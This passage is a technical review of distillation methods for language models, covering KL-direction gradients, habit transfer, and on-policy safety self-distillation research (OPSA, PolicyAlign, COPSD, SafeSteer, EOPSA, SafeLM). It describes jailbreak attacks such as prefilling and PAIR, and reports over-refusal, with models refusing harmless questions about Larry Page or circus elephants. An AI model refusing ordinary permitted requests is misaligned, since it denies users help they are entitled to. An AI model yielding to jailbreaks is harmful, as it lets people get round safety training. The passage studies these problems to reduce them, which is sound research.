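Piskorz and colleagues explain the difference between the KL directions by working out how each changes the student's token scores. As before, p(v) and q(v) are the teacher's and student's probabilities for token v at some prefix. Raising the student's score for v slightly has two effects:

- q(v) rises at a rate of q(v) · (1 − q(v)).
- The probability of every other token u falls at a rate of q(u) · q(v).

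In forward KL, only the term −Σ p(u) · log q(u) depends on the student. The logarithm of q(v) rises at a rate of 1 − q(v), and the logarithm of every other token's probability falls at a rate of q(v). Weighting these changes by the teacher's probabilities, which add up to 1, gives

forward-KL gradient for v = q(v) − p(v)

In reverse KL, the student's probabilities are also the weights. Write K for the reverse KL at this prefix. The changes inside the logarithm cancel out, because the student's probabilities always add up to 1. The changes in the weights leave

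reverse-KL gradient for v = q(v) · ( log [ q(v) / p(v) ] − K )

Training moves each token's score against its gradient. Forward KL strongly raises the score of any token that the teacher favours but to which the student gives little probability. Under reverse KL, the gradient contains the factor q(v), the student's probability for the token, which Strauss and colleagues also found. This factor makes the increase shrink to zero as the student's probability approaches zero.

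Like MiniLLM's penalties, the reverse-KL gradient has no upper limit. If the student splits its probability equally between two tokens and the teacher gives one of them a probability of one in a million, the reverse-KL gradient for that token is about 3.5. The forward-KL gradient for the same token is about 0.5 and can never exceed 1.

The student therefore learns most from reverse KL where it often writes something the teacher would not. Student-written text has many such places. In teacher-written text, the student's main problem may be that it gives too little probability to the teacher's choice, which reverse KL corrects slowly. On the medical questions at the lower learning rate, reverse KL gave 69.3% accuracy with student-written text and only 5.7% with teacher-written text. Forward KL gave 67.0% with student-written text and 68.2% with teacher-written text.

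The same pattern appeared on Countdown in an experiment that drew each token from a blend of the two models' probabilities and gradually changed the blend. Accuracy with forward KL stayed above 80% throughout. With reverse KL at the lower learning rate, accuracy fell sharply as the text became more like the teacher's. The main runs capped the size of each update, which kept reverse KL more stable. Without the cap, reverse KL did much worse, but forward KL still worked.

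When trained with forward KL on its own text, the 1-billion-parameter student was writing almost random tokens on the medical and science questions within 10 to 20 steps. The teacher's predictions for how to continue this text were just as uncertain, so the forward KL was low even though the text was incoherent. The beginnings of answers improved first, which gave the teacher sensible text to continue from, so its predictions could guide the next part. After 50 steps, the student answered 56% of the medical questions correctly when sampled at a lower temperature than in training.

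### Harder puzzles and longer answers

Student-written text did help with generalisation. Piskorz and colleagues tested the students trained on three-number puzzles on a harder version with four numbers. Under both KL directions, students trained on their own text scored 10% to 15% higher than those trained on teacher-written text. This fits the argument from imitation learning, because a student makes more mistakes on harder problems.

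The advantage did not reliably last through further training. The researchers gave 24 distilled students 300 steps of reinforcement learning on four-number puzzles. The two groups with the best final results had learned from teacher-written text and began reinforcement learning with almost no correct answers. One had used forward KL at the lower learning rate, and the other reverse KL at the higher rate. Students distilled with reverse KL at the lower rate improved quickly, but their rewards later collapsed. The student that scores best after distillation may therefore not be the best one to train further with reinforcement learning.

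Student-written text may also have an advantage when answers are longer. The teachers' answers in the main experiments averaged only about 94 to 135 tokens, which leaves little room for errors to compound. On a mathematics dataset where they averaged 622 tokens, student-written text with reverse KL did best, raising the student's score from 53.1% to 59.0%. But the researchers ran each combination only once and reported the best score each student reached at any point in training. The learning rate still determined most of the forgetting.

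No student in the study had more than 1.5 billion parameters, and none wrote more than about 2,000 tokens. The results are good evidence against a general rule that student-written text reduces forgetting, but weaker evidence about large models that reason for many thousands of tokens.

### A teacher told to reason in Spanish

The same study directly tests whether a habit passes from teacher to student. The student was a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the teacher was a model from the same family with 3 billion. For each science question, the teacher received a correct worked answer and an instruction to reason only in Spanish, while the student received only the question. Using Spanish doesn't affect whether an answer is correct, so the test separates the teacher's style from its ability.

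Piskorz and colleagues trained one student for each combination of text source, KL direction and learning rate. They collected 1,000 answers from each student, and GPT-5 judged whether each answer was mainly in Spanish. Of each student's answers, 600 were to medical questions, school mathematics problems and Countdown puzzles, which the students had not trained on.

| | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
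| Teacher-written text | Almost entirely Spanish | Almost entirely Spanish |
| Student-written text | Almost entirely Spanish | Mostly English |

Only the usual form of on-policy distillation failed to pass on the habit. The researchers suggest that when an answer has begun in English, the teacher still assigns substantial probability to continuing in English, despite its instruction to use Spanish. Reverse KL lets the student match that part of the teacher's distribution without also covering the Spanish continuations.

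The two gradients show how this could happen. The table below uses invented probabilities and allows only two options for the next word, one Spanish token and one English token. The last two columns show how strongly training raises the student's score for Spanish.

| Prefix | Student's probability of Spanish | Teacher's probability of Spanish | Push from forward KL | Push from reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
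| Start of the answer | 0.001 | 0.95 | 0.949 | 0.010 |
| After a paragraph in English | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.099 | 0.005 |
| After a paragraph in Spanish | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.090 | 0.216 |

When a student writes its own training text, almost all the prefixes are of the first two kinds. Forward KL pushes the student hard towards Spanish at the start of the answer. Once it begins answers in Spanish, it reaches the third kind of prefix, where the teacher gives Spanish an even higher probability. Reverse KL barely pushes the student towards Spanish, so it keeps writing in English. Teacher-written text provides the third kind of prefix from the beginning of training. The student already gives Spanish a high probability after these prefixes, so reverse KL can raise it further, and the change may spread to the start of its answers because the same weights produce every token.

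Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues saw another accidental habit pass from teacher to student during on-policy training. Their teachers could see a source text or worked example and sometimes opened with phrases such as "Based on the text...". The students began to do the same, even though they had no text to refer to. Forward KL worked best in that study, and if those students were trained with it, this agrees with the Spanish result. Ignoring the loss on the first few tokens of each answer largely removed the habit without reducing accuracy.

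The Spanish test had only one run per combination, and it tested a habit that came from an instruction. A teacher trained to write Spanish might keep assigning it a higher probability even after an English paragraph. In that case, the results in the second row of the table would be closer to those in the first, but reverse KL would still push the student only weakly toward Spanish.

### Why shorter reasoning passed on-policy

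On-policy distillation with reverse KL can pass on a habit in other circumstances. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles*, a post about the training program Miles, describes an experiment with the 35-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The teacher was a version of this model trained with reinforcement learning to solve mathematics problems with less reasoning. The student was the same model before that training. It received no reward for correct or short answers, only the teacher's grades.

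| | Accuracy | Typical answer length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 88.7% | 6,248 |
| Student before distillation | 84.6% | 18,675 |
| Student after distillation | 89.5% | 5,500 to 6,700 |

Most of the change in length came right after the first update. The average reverse KL per token started at only about 0.045 and fell to 0.010, so a small difference at each token had added up to answers three times as long.

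The student probably learned to reason more briefly because it already had some tendency to stop. Suppose the student has a 5% chance of ending its reasoning after each paragraph and the teacher has a 15% chance. The student then writes 20 paragraphs on average and the teacher about 7. By the formulas above, reverse KL raises the student's score for stopping by 0.057, more than half of forward KL's 0.100. At the start of the Spanish example, the increase from reverse KL was only about a hundredth of the increase from forward KL.

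The teacher's habit was also in its weights, and reading a long answer probably did not make it more likely to continue at length. It could still favour stopping wherever the student could stop. The Spanish teacher had only an instruction in its prompt, and each English sentence from the student made it more likely to continue in English. A student can also stop at many points in an answer, but its first few words largely settle the language.

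The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which of these explanations matters most. The Miles student was more than 20 times as large as the Spanish one and started as an earlier version of its teacher. A clearer test would use one student and two teachers, one instructed to write Spanish and the other trained to do so. Repeating this test with a student that already answered in Spanish a tenth of the time would show how much the starting probability matters.

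The Miles experiment also didn't train a student on the teacher's text, so it doesn't show that on-policy training passes on short reasoning better than imitation does. *Reasoning Compression with Mixed-Policy Distillation* (2026) compared on-policy and off-policy training for shortening reasoning and reports that a mixture of the two worked better than either alone. In the mixture, the student writes an answer, a larger teacher rewrites it more concisely, and the student learns from the rewritten version. The student therefore gets an example of a shorter answer that is still based on its own reasoning.

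Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues found that their on-policy method was good at adding skills and knowledge, but struggled to turn a model that answered directly into one that wrote out its reasoning first. This limit also suggests that the student's starting habits matter.

How well distillation transfers a disposition such as caution may therefore depend largely on what the student already does. If the student already refuses some harmful requests, reverse KL can make those refusals more common, as it did with stopping in the Miles experiment, but it can do little for a student that always complies.

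## Safety training by a copy of the model that has been given rules

Most chat models already refuse some harmful requests, and safety rules in the prompt can make them refuse more. On-policy self-distillation uses that difference for training. The teacher is a copy of the student whose prompt includes a worked solution, a policy or a constitution, or whose internal activations have been adjusted. The student answers without these changes, and the teacher grades its answer. If this works, the student behaves as though it had the rules, and developers no longer need to put them in every prompt.

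Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, used this method for mathematics. Write x for the question and c for the extra information. For an answer of L tokens,

loss = (1/L) · Σₙ D(teacher's next-token probabilities given x, c and prefix n, student's given x and prefix n)

where D is the chosen divergence. This is on-policy GKD, except that only the teacher receives c. Zhao and colleagues used a reference solution as c and kept the teacher at the student's starting weights. Over four sets of competition problems, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved from 50.0% to 52.2%. Reinforcement learning brought it to 51.3% with eight answers per problem instead of one, and fine-tuning on the solutions left it at 50.0%.

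### One harmful request and one harmless one

Suppose the rules require the teacher to refuse requests for help with fraud and to answer ordinary questions. One user asks for a phishing email and another asks how to kill a Python process. The probabilities in the table are invented, and a response can open only with a refusal or an answer. As in the Spanish example, the last two columns show how strongly training raises the student's score for refusing.

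| Request | Student's probability of refusing | Teacher's probability of refusing | Push from forward KL | Push from reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing email | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Python process, balanced rules | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Python process, rules that make the teacher too cautious | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.07 |

On the phishing request, both divergences push the student strongly towards refusing. Reverse KL can do this because the student already refuses 30% of the time. Balanced rules leave the student almost unchanged on the harmless request, but rules that make the teacher too cautious teach the student to refuse harmless requests, which is called over-refusal.

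If the student starts to write the phishing email anyway, the teacher, which has the rules in its prompt, may still give a high probability to "However" or "I can't" after the first line.

### On-policy grading or fine-tuning on the model's own safe answers

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide the closest comparison with off-policy training in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*. Their method, OPSA, gives the teacher one instruction for harmful requests and another for harmless ones. The off-policy method, ThinkSafe, has the same model write answers under an instruction to refuse, filters out the unsafe ones, and fine-tunes the model on the rest. Both methods used the same learning rate and drew prompts from the same dataset.

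| Model | Unsafe answers, ThinkSafe | Unsafe answers, OPSA | Harmless requests refused, ThinkSafe | Harmless requests refused, OPSA | Reasoning score, ThinkSafe | Reasoning score, OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 19.0 | 15.4 | 14.8 | 6.4 | 44.3 | 48.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 13.8 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 11.9 | 67.8 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.1 | 1.9 | 8.1 | 6.2 | 83.3 | 86.6 |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | 42.0 | 32.3 | 13.9 | 6.3 | 57.6 | 60.9 |
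| R1-Distill 8B | 10.0 | 8.8 | 8.0 | 4.1 | 71.1 | 71.8 |

OPSA gave fewer unsafe answers on four of the five models and had a higher reasoning score on all five. A combined safety score, which also counts over-refusal, rose by 4.0 points on average. But the methods differ in more than who wrote the text, because OPSA also used the teacher's probabilities, a mixture of forward and reverse KL, and an instruction the researchers selected from 30 candidates.

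Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EOPSA*, reran OPSA and ThinkSafe on three models. OPSA was safer on all three, by 4 to 23 points, but it also refused more harmless requests on all three. On a 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill model, it refused 12.6% of them, against 4.2% for ThinkSafe. Its reasoning score was slightly lower than ThinkSafe's on two models and higher on the third. The evidence that OPSA improves safety is therefore stronger than the evidence that it improves reasoning or reduces over-refusal.

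*PolicyAlign* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) started from a written safety policy. A stronger model read the policy and wrote requests that would violate it. The researchers kept the requests for which the student most strongly preferred the answer it gave without the policy to the one it gave with the policy in its prompt. They then used reverse KL to train the student towards a teacher that had the policy. On one test, the student resisted 88% of jailbreak attempts (prompts written to get round a model's safety training) when the training requests were selected this way, compared with 74% when they were selected at random.

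The next table gives the average attack success rate across four tests and the share of requests answered on XSTest, a set of prompts that sound dangerous but are mostly harmless.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B, attack success | Llama 3.2 3B, XSTest answered | Qwen2.5 7B, attack success | Qwen2.5 7B, XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 19.3% | 92.0% | 31.5% | 94.4% |
| Policy in the prompt | 8.2% | 68.8% | 19.3% | 85.2% |
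| Fine-tuning on safe answers | 5.6% | 73.2% | 8.0% | 81.6% |
| Reinforcement learning with a policy-based reward | 5.6% | 79.4% | 7.5% | 82.0% |
| PolicyAlign | 4.7% | 90.0% | 7.0% | 88.8% |

PolicyAlign made models slightly safer than fine-tuning did and caused much less over-refusal. The Qwen model's average score on knowledge, science and mathematics tests was 43.8% before training, 44.6% after PolicyAlign and 38.0% after fine-tuning. Another model wrote the safe answers used for fine-tuning, so some of the damage may come from imitating an unfamiliar style. ThinkSafe avoids this by using the model's own text.

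### Caution that shortens every answer

A student can keep answering requests and still become less helpful. In *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher a constitution, a set of general safety principles, and trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that reads both images and text. Judge models compared the student's answers with the original model's, on a scale where 50 means neither was better. The student scored 64.5 for safety but only 25.0 for helpfulness.

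The constitution made the teacher's answers shorter, less varied and more like refusals, and the student copied this. For example, when asked how circuses train elephants, the original model described the methods and explained why critics consider them abusive. The trained student said it couldn't help, then added general remarks about cruelty.

Wen and colleagues explain this by treating safety and expressiveness (how full and varied the answers are) as two linked directions in the model's internal representation. In their simplified model,

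change in expressiveness ≈ [ ρ / (1 − ρ²) ] × pressure from the safety rules

where ρ measures the link between the two. If ρ is 0, the rules leave expressiveness alone. If ρ is −0.5, each unit of safety pressure lowers expressiveness by about 0.67 units. They call this geometric leakage. A worked solution gives the model a target to move towards, while a constitution mainly marks out what to avoid, so nothing in it keeps an answer full. The derivation assumes that ρ is negative, so it offers a possible mechanism but doesn't show that this is the cause.

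The researchers' remedy, COPSD, first fine-tunes the teacher to stay expressive when it is given the constitution. Some training examples pair the constitution with the original model's ordinary answers. Others pair it with safe answers from stronger models. The original model rewrites these safe answers, and the researchers sample them to match its usual answer lengths. COPSD then applies on-policy distillation. The scores below are for the same 4-billion-parameter model.

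| Training | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy, teacher with constitution | 64.5 | 25.0 |
| The same, adding forward KL where the teacher is uncertain | 50.8 | 45.9 |
| Fine-tuning without the constitution | 59.6 | 56.5 |
| On-policy, with that fine-tuned model as teacher | 62.1 | 62.7 |
| COPSD | 77.8 | 81.3 |

Adding forward KL restored most of the helpfulness but removed nearly all of the safety gain. The third and fourth rows come closest to testing on-policy training itself, and they differ by only a few points. Most of COPSD's lead therefore seems to come from its better-prepared teacher. Fine-tuning a student on text that this teacher wrote with the constitution in its prompt would have been a more direct comparison, but Wen and colleagues did not do this.

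PolicyAlign's good XSTest results don't rule out the same problem, because XSTest records whether a model answers a request, not how much information the answer contains.

### How a student can avoid its teacher's over-refusal

In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) built a teacher that refuses almost everything. They compared a model's internal activations on 160 harmful and 160 harmless instructions to find a direction associated with refusal, then added that direction to the activations at one layer for every token. When asked "Who is Larry Page?", a Llama model steered this way replied that it couldn't help with illegal activities, while the student gave an ordinary short biography.

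The table compares the original models, the trained students and the steered teachers. The attack success rates are averages over seven tests, and the harmless requests are 805 everyday instructions.

| Model | Attack success: original | Student | Teacher | Harmless requests refused: original | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 2.9% | 0.9% | 0.1% | 2.2% | 4.0% | 98.4% |
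| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.6% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 1.4% | 2.7% | 96.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.3% | 4.1% | 0.0% | 2.1% | 2.2% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.8% | 3.5% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 100% |

Of the design choices, the set of training prompts is the most likely cause. The student trained on only 100 prompts, all harmful. The teacher would have refused the question about Larry Page, but it never graded an answer to a question like that. The student could already tell many harmful requests from harmless ones, so training could strengthen some tendency to refuse that it already had.

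SafeSteer also limits the loss to 50 tokens associated with refusal, such as "Sorry", "illegal" and "unethical". To find them, Li and colleagues had the teacher refuse harmless requests and picked the tokens whose probability the steering most consistently raised. Applying the loss to the whole vocabulary instead lowered scores in mathematics and programming by 0.4 to 3.9 points. But Li and colleagues did not measure over-refusal in that version, so the experiment doesn't show that the limit prevents it.

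PolicyAlign supports the explanation based on prompts. It also trained only on requests that break the rules, but it did not use a short list of refusal tokens. The original Llama model, with the policy in its prompt, answered 68.8% of XSTest requests, while the student answered 90.0%. But harmful prompts alone may not be enough, because the same model answered only 73.2% after fine-tuning on safe answers to policy-based prompts.

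The SafeSteer students also avoided over-refusal partly because they changed so little. Training lasted about 25 steps, and the two Llama students picked up only a small part of their teachers' extra refusals. The loss may also have contributed. It adds up q(v) · log [ q(v) / p(v) ] over only the 50 listed tokens, without rescaling the probabilities. Each term is lowest when the student's probability is about 37% of the teacher's (a factor of 1/e), so even perfect training wouldn't reproduce the teacher's probabilities. Rescaling made three of the four students safer but lowered every student's average general-ability score.

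Li and colleagues compared SafeSteer with several other safety-training methods, but not with fine-tuning on text written by the steered teacher. Their results show that a student can avoid its teacher's over-refusal, but they don't establish that the student has to write its own training text to do so.

### After the student has begun to comply

The best evidence that on-policy training teaches a model to stop partway through an unsafe reply comes from prefilling attacks, which start the reply with unsafe text, as if the model had already written "Sure, here is how". Fu and colleagues found that OPSA resisted these attacks better than ThinkSafe on all five models. On the 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill model, the attack success rate was 3.6% with OPSA and 14.3% with ThinkSafe. On the two larger Qwen3 models, no prefilling attack succeeded against OPSA. However, OPSA did worse than ThinkSafe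 on three of the five models against PAIR, an attack in which another model keeps rewriting the request until it works.

The teacher's guidance becomes less reliable as an unsafe answer gets longer, as also happens in long mathematics answers. Liu and colleagues let an untrained student begin answers to harmful requests, then had the teacher, with its refusal instructions, finish them. The share of answers that ended up safe, which they call the teacher rescue rate, fell sharply as the student's part grew.

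EOPSA deals with this by limiting the length of the student's answers. It tests limits of 128, 256 and 1,024 tokens and uses the longest one at which the rescue rate is at least 75%. In one run, training began at 128 tokens and moved to 1,024 after 50 steps, once the student had become safer. The table gives the average share of harmful requests that a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student handled safely.

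| Limit on answer length | Handled safely |
|---|---|
| 32 tokens | 80.3% |
| 128 tokens | 84.2% |
| 512 tokens | 85.1% |
| 1,024 tokens | 82.8% |
| Adaptive | 86.1% |

The adaptive limit was only one point better than the best fixed limit. Choosing which tokens to grade helped more. About 8% of tokens accounted for 80% of the KL divergence, but most of those tokens reflected grammar or style rather than safety. EOPSA graded only the tokens where the teacher and student seemed to disagree about safety, such as where the teacher preferred "But" and the student preferred "First". This raised the share of safe responses to 91.2%.

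Liu and colleagues also compared the complete method, EOPSA, with two kinds of fine-tuning on the same Qwen3 model. ThinkSafe, which trains the student on its own saved answers, handled 79.5% of harmful requests safely, and STAR-1, which uses safe answers from stronger models, handled 88.3%. ThinkSafe was less safe but refused the fewest harmless requests, at 2.6%, compared with 6.2% for EOPSA and 22.8% for STAR-1.

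### When a worked solution does harm

The main objection to self-distillation is that giving the teacher extra information can make it a worse guide for a student that lacks that information. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) trained five reasoning models with teachers that could see full solutions. Average accuracy on three mathematics competitions fell for all five. The largest drop was for Qwen3 1.7B, from 37.2% to 30.8%, a relative drop of 17%.

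They then trained the same student with a larger Qwen3 teacher, with and without the solution.

| Teacher for Qwen3 1.7B | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No further training | 37.2% |
| Larger model, no solution | 39.2% |
| Larger model with the solution | 35.0% |
| Copy of the student with the solution | 30.8% |

On-policy training helped when the teacher was given only the problem and did harm when it was also given the solution. Adding only the final answer did less harm than adding the full solution.

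The likely reason is that a teacher with the solution has little need to express doubt. A student without the solution may need to write "wait" or "but", check a step and try another route. In one response that reached the correct answer, the teacher with the solution gave the student's "but" a log-ratio of −12.70, which is a very large penalty. Students of the larger teacher wrote "wait" 3.79 times per 1,000 tokens when the teacher hadn't seen the solution, and 2.54 times when it had. The loss of accuracy appeared mainly when the models could write more than 30,000 tokens. With short limits, the trained models often did as well as before or better.

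Kaur and colleagues do not claim to have proved this explanation, and they tested only tasks with checkable answers. Their result is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' gains because the harm depends on how the student writes during training. Qwen3 4B kept its accuracy when they switched off its long reasoning during training.

The same reason applies less strongly to rules. The student can't see the facts in a solution when it answers, but it can judge from the request itself whether it is being asked to help with fraud. Rules can even make words of doubt more likely. In EOPSA, the teacher with refusal instructions often favoured "But" or "Wait" where the student was about to comply.

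Some safety teachers, however, do get information that works like a solution. OPSA's teacher receives different instructions for harmful and harmless requests, so its prompt shows which kind it has been given. The teacher therefore doesn't have to judge borderline cases as the student does. The constitution in Wen and colleagues' experiment caused a different kind of harm by making the teacher's answers short, whether or not the student could have applied the same principles.

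### What the model can already do

Adding rules or steering to a model can only bring out behaviour that it is already able to produce. Fu and colleagues measured this before training with the teacher flip rate, which is how often an instruction turns the frozen model's unsafe answers into safe ones. They trained three models with three instructions each, and the flip rates ranged from 9% to 78%. In every model, a higher flip rate led to fewer unsafe answers after training.

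A student can still become safer than the original model is with the rules in its prompt. With PolicyAlign, the Qwen2.5 student's attack success rate was 7.0%, compared with 19.3% for the original model given the rules. The teacher's weights in that experiment were a running average of the student's, so the teacher probably became safer as the student improved. However, this improvement depends on the first teacher giving some useful guidance.

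Li and colleagues say that SafeSteer needs a model that can already refuse, which rules out models that have had only general pre-training. If a model has never learned to refuse, developers need to teach it using another model or new training data.

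## Passing a safety-pretrained model's caution to other model families

In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a small, separate model as the teacher. Its developers had built safety into its pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict general text. Shang, Zhang and colleagues trained one student on-policy and another off-policy from this teacher, which allows a direct comparison of how well each method passes on a desired disposition.

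The researchers wanted to know whether the caution would last. After pretraining, developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests using a comparatively small set of examples, and later training can undo this even when its data is harmless. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which fine-tuning on harmless examples weakened a model's safety, and how much it weakened depended on which examples were used.

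### Safety in the pretraining text

The teacher was SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model that Maini, Goyal and colleagues described in *Safety Pretraining* (2025). They scored web pages from 0 to 5 for harmful content. A language model rewrote pages that scored 1 to 3 to explain the risks or the context. For example, a page about a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. They turned the worst pages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and into articles about why such requests are wrong. They also inserted a warning tag at random points in unsafe text.

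To test these changes, they gave each model the same safety training, fine-tuned it on the arithmetic problems in GSM8K, and then sent it harmful requests.

| Pretraining text | Attack success rate after arithmetic training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| With rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| With refusals as well | 25.1% |
| With moral education as well | 20.0% |

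Adding the warning tags lowered the rate to about 8%. Removing unsafe pages without replacing them made the model less safe. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model doesn't learn how to respond to unsafe text if it has never seen any.

SafeLM is weak in other respects. Shang and colleagues found that it averaged 27.4% on four tests of general ability, compared with 48.0% for SmolLM2, an ordinary model of the same size. Its MMLU score was 26.6%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Maini and colleagues had found no such loss when they compared safety pretraining with pretraining on ordinary web text, so something other than safety pretraining may have caused the weakness. Shang and colleagues wanted a student to learn SafeLM's caution and keep its own abilities.

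### Training the first student

The first student was SmolLM2, which uses the same tokens as SafeLM. The prompts came from the rewritten pages, refusals and moral education articles in SafeLM's pretraining data. The on-policy student wrote two continuations of each prompt, each up to 256 tokens long. Training then used reverse KL to compare the student with SafeLM on the student's 16 most likely tokens at each position. The off-policy student learned from SafeLM's continuations with forward KL.

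SafeLM had only learned to continue text at this stage, so a student that copied it might become worse at following instructions. To prevent this, Shang and colleagues added ordinary fine-tuning on example conversations:

total loss = 0.7 · distillation loss + 0.3 · fine-tuning loss

The examples included two safety datasets, so every student also learned to refuse from fixed text. In a later experiment with a Llama student, leaving out the fine-tuning loss lowered average general ability from 51.1% to 47.4%. It also made the student's caution less durable. Arithmetic training raised the attack success rate by 13.5 points, compared with 9.9 points with the loss included.

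### Almost the same until the arithmetic

Shang and colleagues measured attack success on four sets of harmful requests, using a classifier to judge the answers. They then fine-tuned each model on GSM8K for one pass through the data and repeated the test. The table gives averages. The general ability scores are from before the arithmetic training.

| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | General ability |
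|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM, after its own safety training | 0.16% | 0.80% | 27.4% |
| Student with ordinary safety training | 2.58% | 14.16% | 48.0% |
| Student distilled off-policy from SafeLM | 0.31% | 15.47% | 46.5% |
| Student distilled on-policy from SafeLM | 0.16% | 5.16% | 48.2% |
| Student distilled on-policy from an ordinary safety-trained teacher | 1.78% | 15.82% | 48.1% |

Before the arithmetic training, the two students distilled from SafeLM were only 0.15 points apart, possibly because all the students shared the same safety examples. Afterwards, the off-policy student complied with three times as many harmful requests as the on-policy one. A developer who tested the students only before the arithmetic training would have concluded that both methods worked equally well.

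In this experiment, caution lasted only when the student was trained on-policy with SafeLM as the teacher. The off-policy student's caution lasted no better than that of the student with ordinary safety training. The student trained on-policy with an ordinary safety-trained teacher did just as badly.

Shang and colleagues report no repeated runs, so the differences among the three less durable students may be noise. The on-policy student's lead is more convincing because it appeared on all four sets of requests. On JailbreakBench, for example, its attack success rate after arithmetic training was 5%, compared with 16% for the off-policy student.

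The size of the effect probably depends on the training settings. After arithmetic training, Maini and colleagues measured 38.8% for their ordinary model and about 8% for SafeLM, both much higher than the corresponding figures from Shang and colleagues.

Answers saved during on-policy training show how the student's refusals developed. One request was for the best tools for collecting email addresses from websites. The original model listed some. After 250 training steps, the student apologised but still offered information about popular tools. By step 500, it refused without recommending any.

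### Is the student's own text the reason?

Shang and colleagues give the usual argument for on-policy training: SafeLM can correct the student in unsafe situations that its own text rarely enters.

As evidence, they had the original SmolLM2 continue harmful prompts and found the points where it wrote harmful words. They then measured how much each kind of training had changed the probability of those words at the same points. On-policy distillation lowered the probabilities far more than off-policy distillation did, and almost as much as in SafeLM itself. Ordinary safety training had little effect. They show results for only five words, which they chose because both SafeLM and the on-policy student strongly suppressed them. This choice favours the on-policy student, so its lead on these words is weak evidence of how large its lead would be on harmful words in general.

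The explanation also holds only if the student wrote unsafe text during training. The prompts came from material written to be safe, and Shang and colleagues do not report how often the student's continuations were unsafe.

The KL direction is another possible cause, because the on-policy student used reverse KL and the off-policy student used forward KL. When Piskorz and colleagues varied KL direction and the source of the text separately, KL direction affected task accuracy more. Reverse KL could also make caution more durable. Suppose the student gives a harmful word a probability of 1%, SafeLM gives it 0.01%, and we treat all other words as a single alternative. The reverse KL gradient then pushes the harmful word's score down about 4.6 times as hard as the forward KL gradient does. If reverse KL leaves harmful words with lower probabilities, later training may have to change the model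 more to make them likely again.

Two more students would help separate these explanations, one trained with forward KL on its own text and the other with reverse KL on SafeLM's text. Without them, the results show that the usual on-policy method passed on more lasting caution than the usual off-policy method, but not how much of the difference came from training on the student's own text.

The usual on-policy method had failed to pass on the habit of reasoning in Spanish. SmolLM2 may have been easier to change because it was also learning to refuse from example conversations, so it produced some refusals that reverse KL could strengthen.

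None of the four ability tests measures over-refusal, which could account for some of the on-policy student's low attack success rate.

### When the models use different tokens

SafeLM and SmolLM2 divide text into the same tokens, but Llama divides it differently. "Ammonium" is one token for SafeLM but two for Llama 3.2, "ammon" and "ium". This creates two problems for a teacher that grades token by token. The two models' tokens don't line up, and each model gives probabilities for a different list of tokens.

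In *Towards Cross-Tokenizer Distillation*, Boizard, El Haddad and colleagues (2024) proposed a simple solution called Universal Logit Distillation (ULD). It pairs the two models' tokens by position and drops any left over from the longer sequence. For each pair, it sorts each model's probabilities from highest to lowest, pads the shorter list with zeros, and adds up the differences between probabilities of the same rank.

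Hugging Face's *Unlocking On-Policy Distillation for Any Model Family* (2025) introduced a more careful method, General On-Policy Logit Distillation (GOLD), which first groups tokens that cover the same stretch of text. The table shows how the two methods pair tokens at the end of a refusal to help "with ammonium nitrate", assuming both models split the other words the same way.

| SafeLM's token | Llama's token under ULD | Llama's tokens under GOLD |
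|---|---|---|
| with | with | with |
| ammonium | ammon | ammon + ium |
| nitrate | ium | nitrate |
| . | nitrate | . |

ULD gets every pair after "with" wrong and drops Llama's full stop. GOLD keeps the pairs aligned by multiplying probabilities within a group. If Llama gives "ammon" a probability of 0.5 and then "ium" 0.9, the probability of the whole word is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. GOLD also multiplies by 0.9 the probability of each token Llama could have written instead of "ammon". This is an approximation, because "ium" would rarely follow those tokens.

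GOLD then divides the two vocabularies into matched and unmatched tokens. A token is matched if both vocabularies contain exactly the same string, as they probably do for "Sorry". Shang and colleagues compared matched tokens directly, using a Jensen–Shannon divergence, and unmatched tokens by rank, as in ULD. They weighted the matched part by the share of SafeLM's vocabulary that also appears in the student's.

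Comparing probabilities only by rank is a poor way to teach caution. Suppose the teacher opens its reply with "Sorry" 90% of the time and "Sure" 10% of the time, while the student does the reverse. Both sorted lists are 0.9 and 0.1, so ULD measures no difference between a model that usually refuses and one that usually complies. Comparing the probabilities word by word gives a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.37.

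Boizard and colleagues partly avoided this problem by also training their students to predict each token of the teacher's text. In Shang and colleagues' test of ULD, the student wrote the text, so it had only the rank comparison to learn from.

### The Llama students

Shang and colleagues used SafeLM to train two larger Llama models, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters.

| Student and training | Attack success before | Attack success after | General ability |
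|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, ordinary safety training | 0.55% | 18.74% | 51.3% |
| Llama 3B, on-policy with ULD | 1.05% | 23.58% | 49.1% |
| Llama 3B, on-policy with GOLD | 1.70% | 11.57% | 51.1% |
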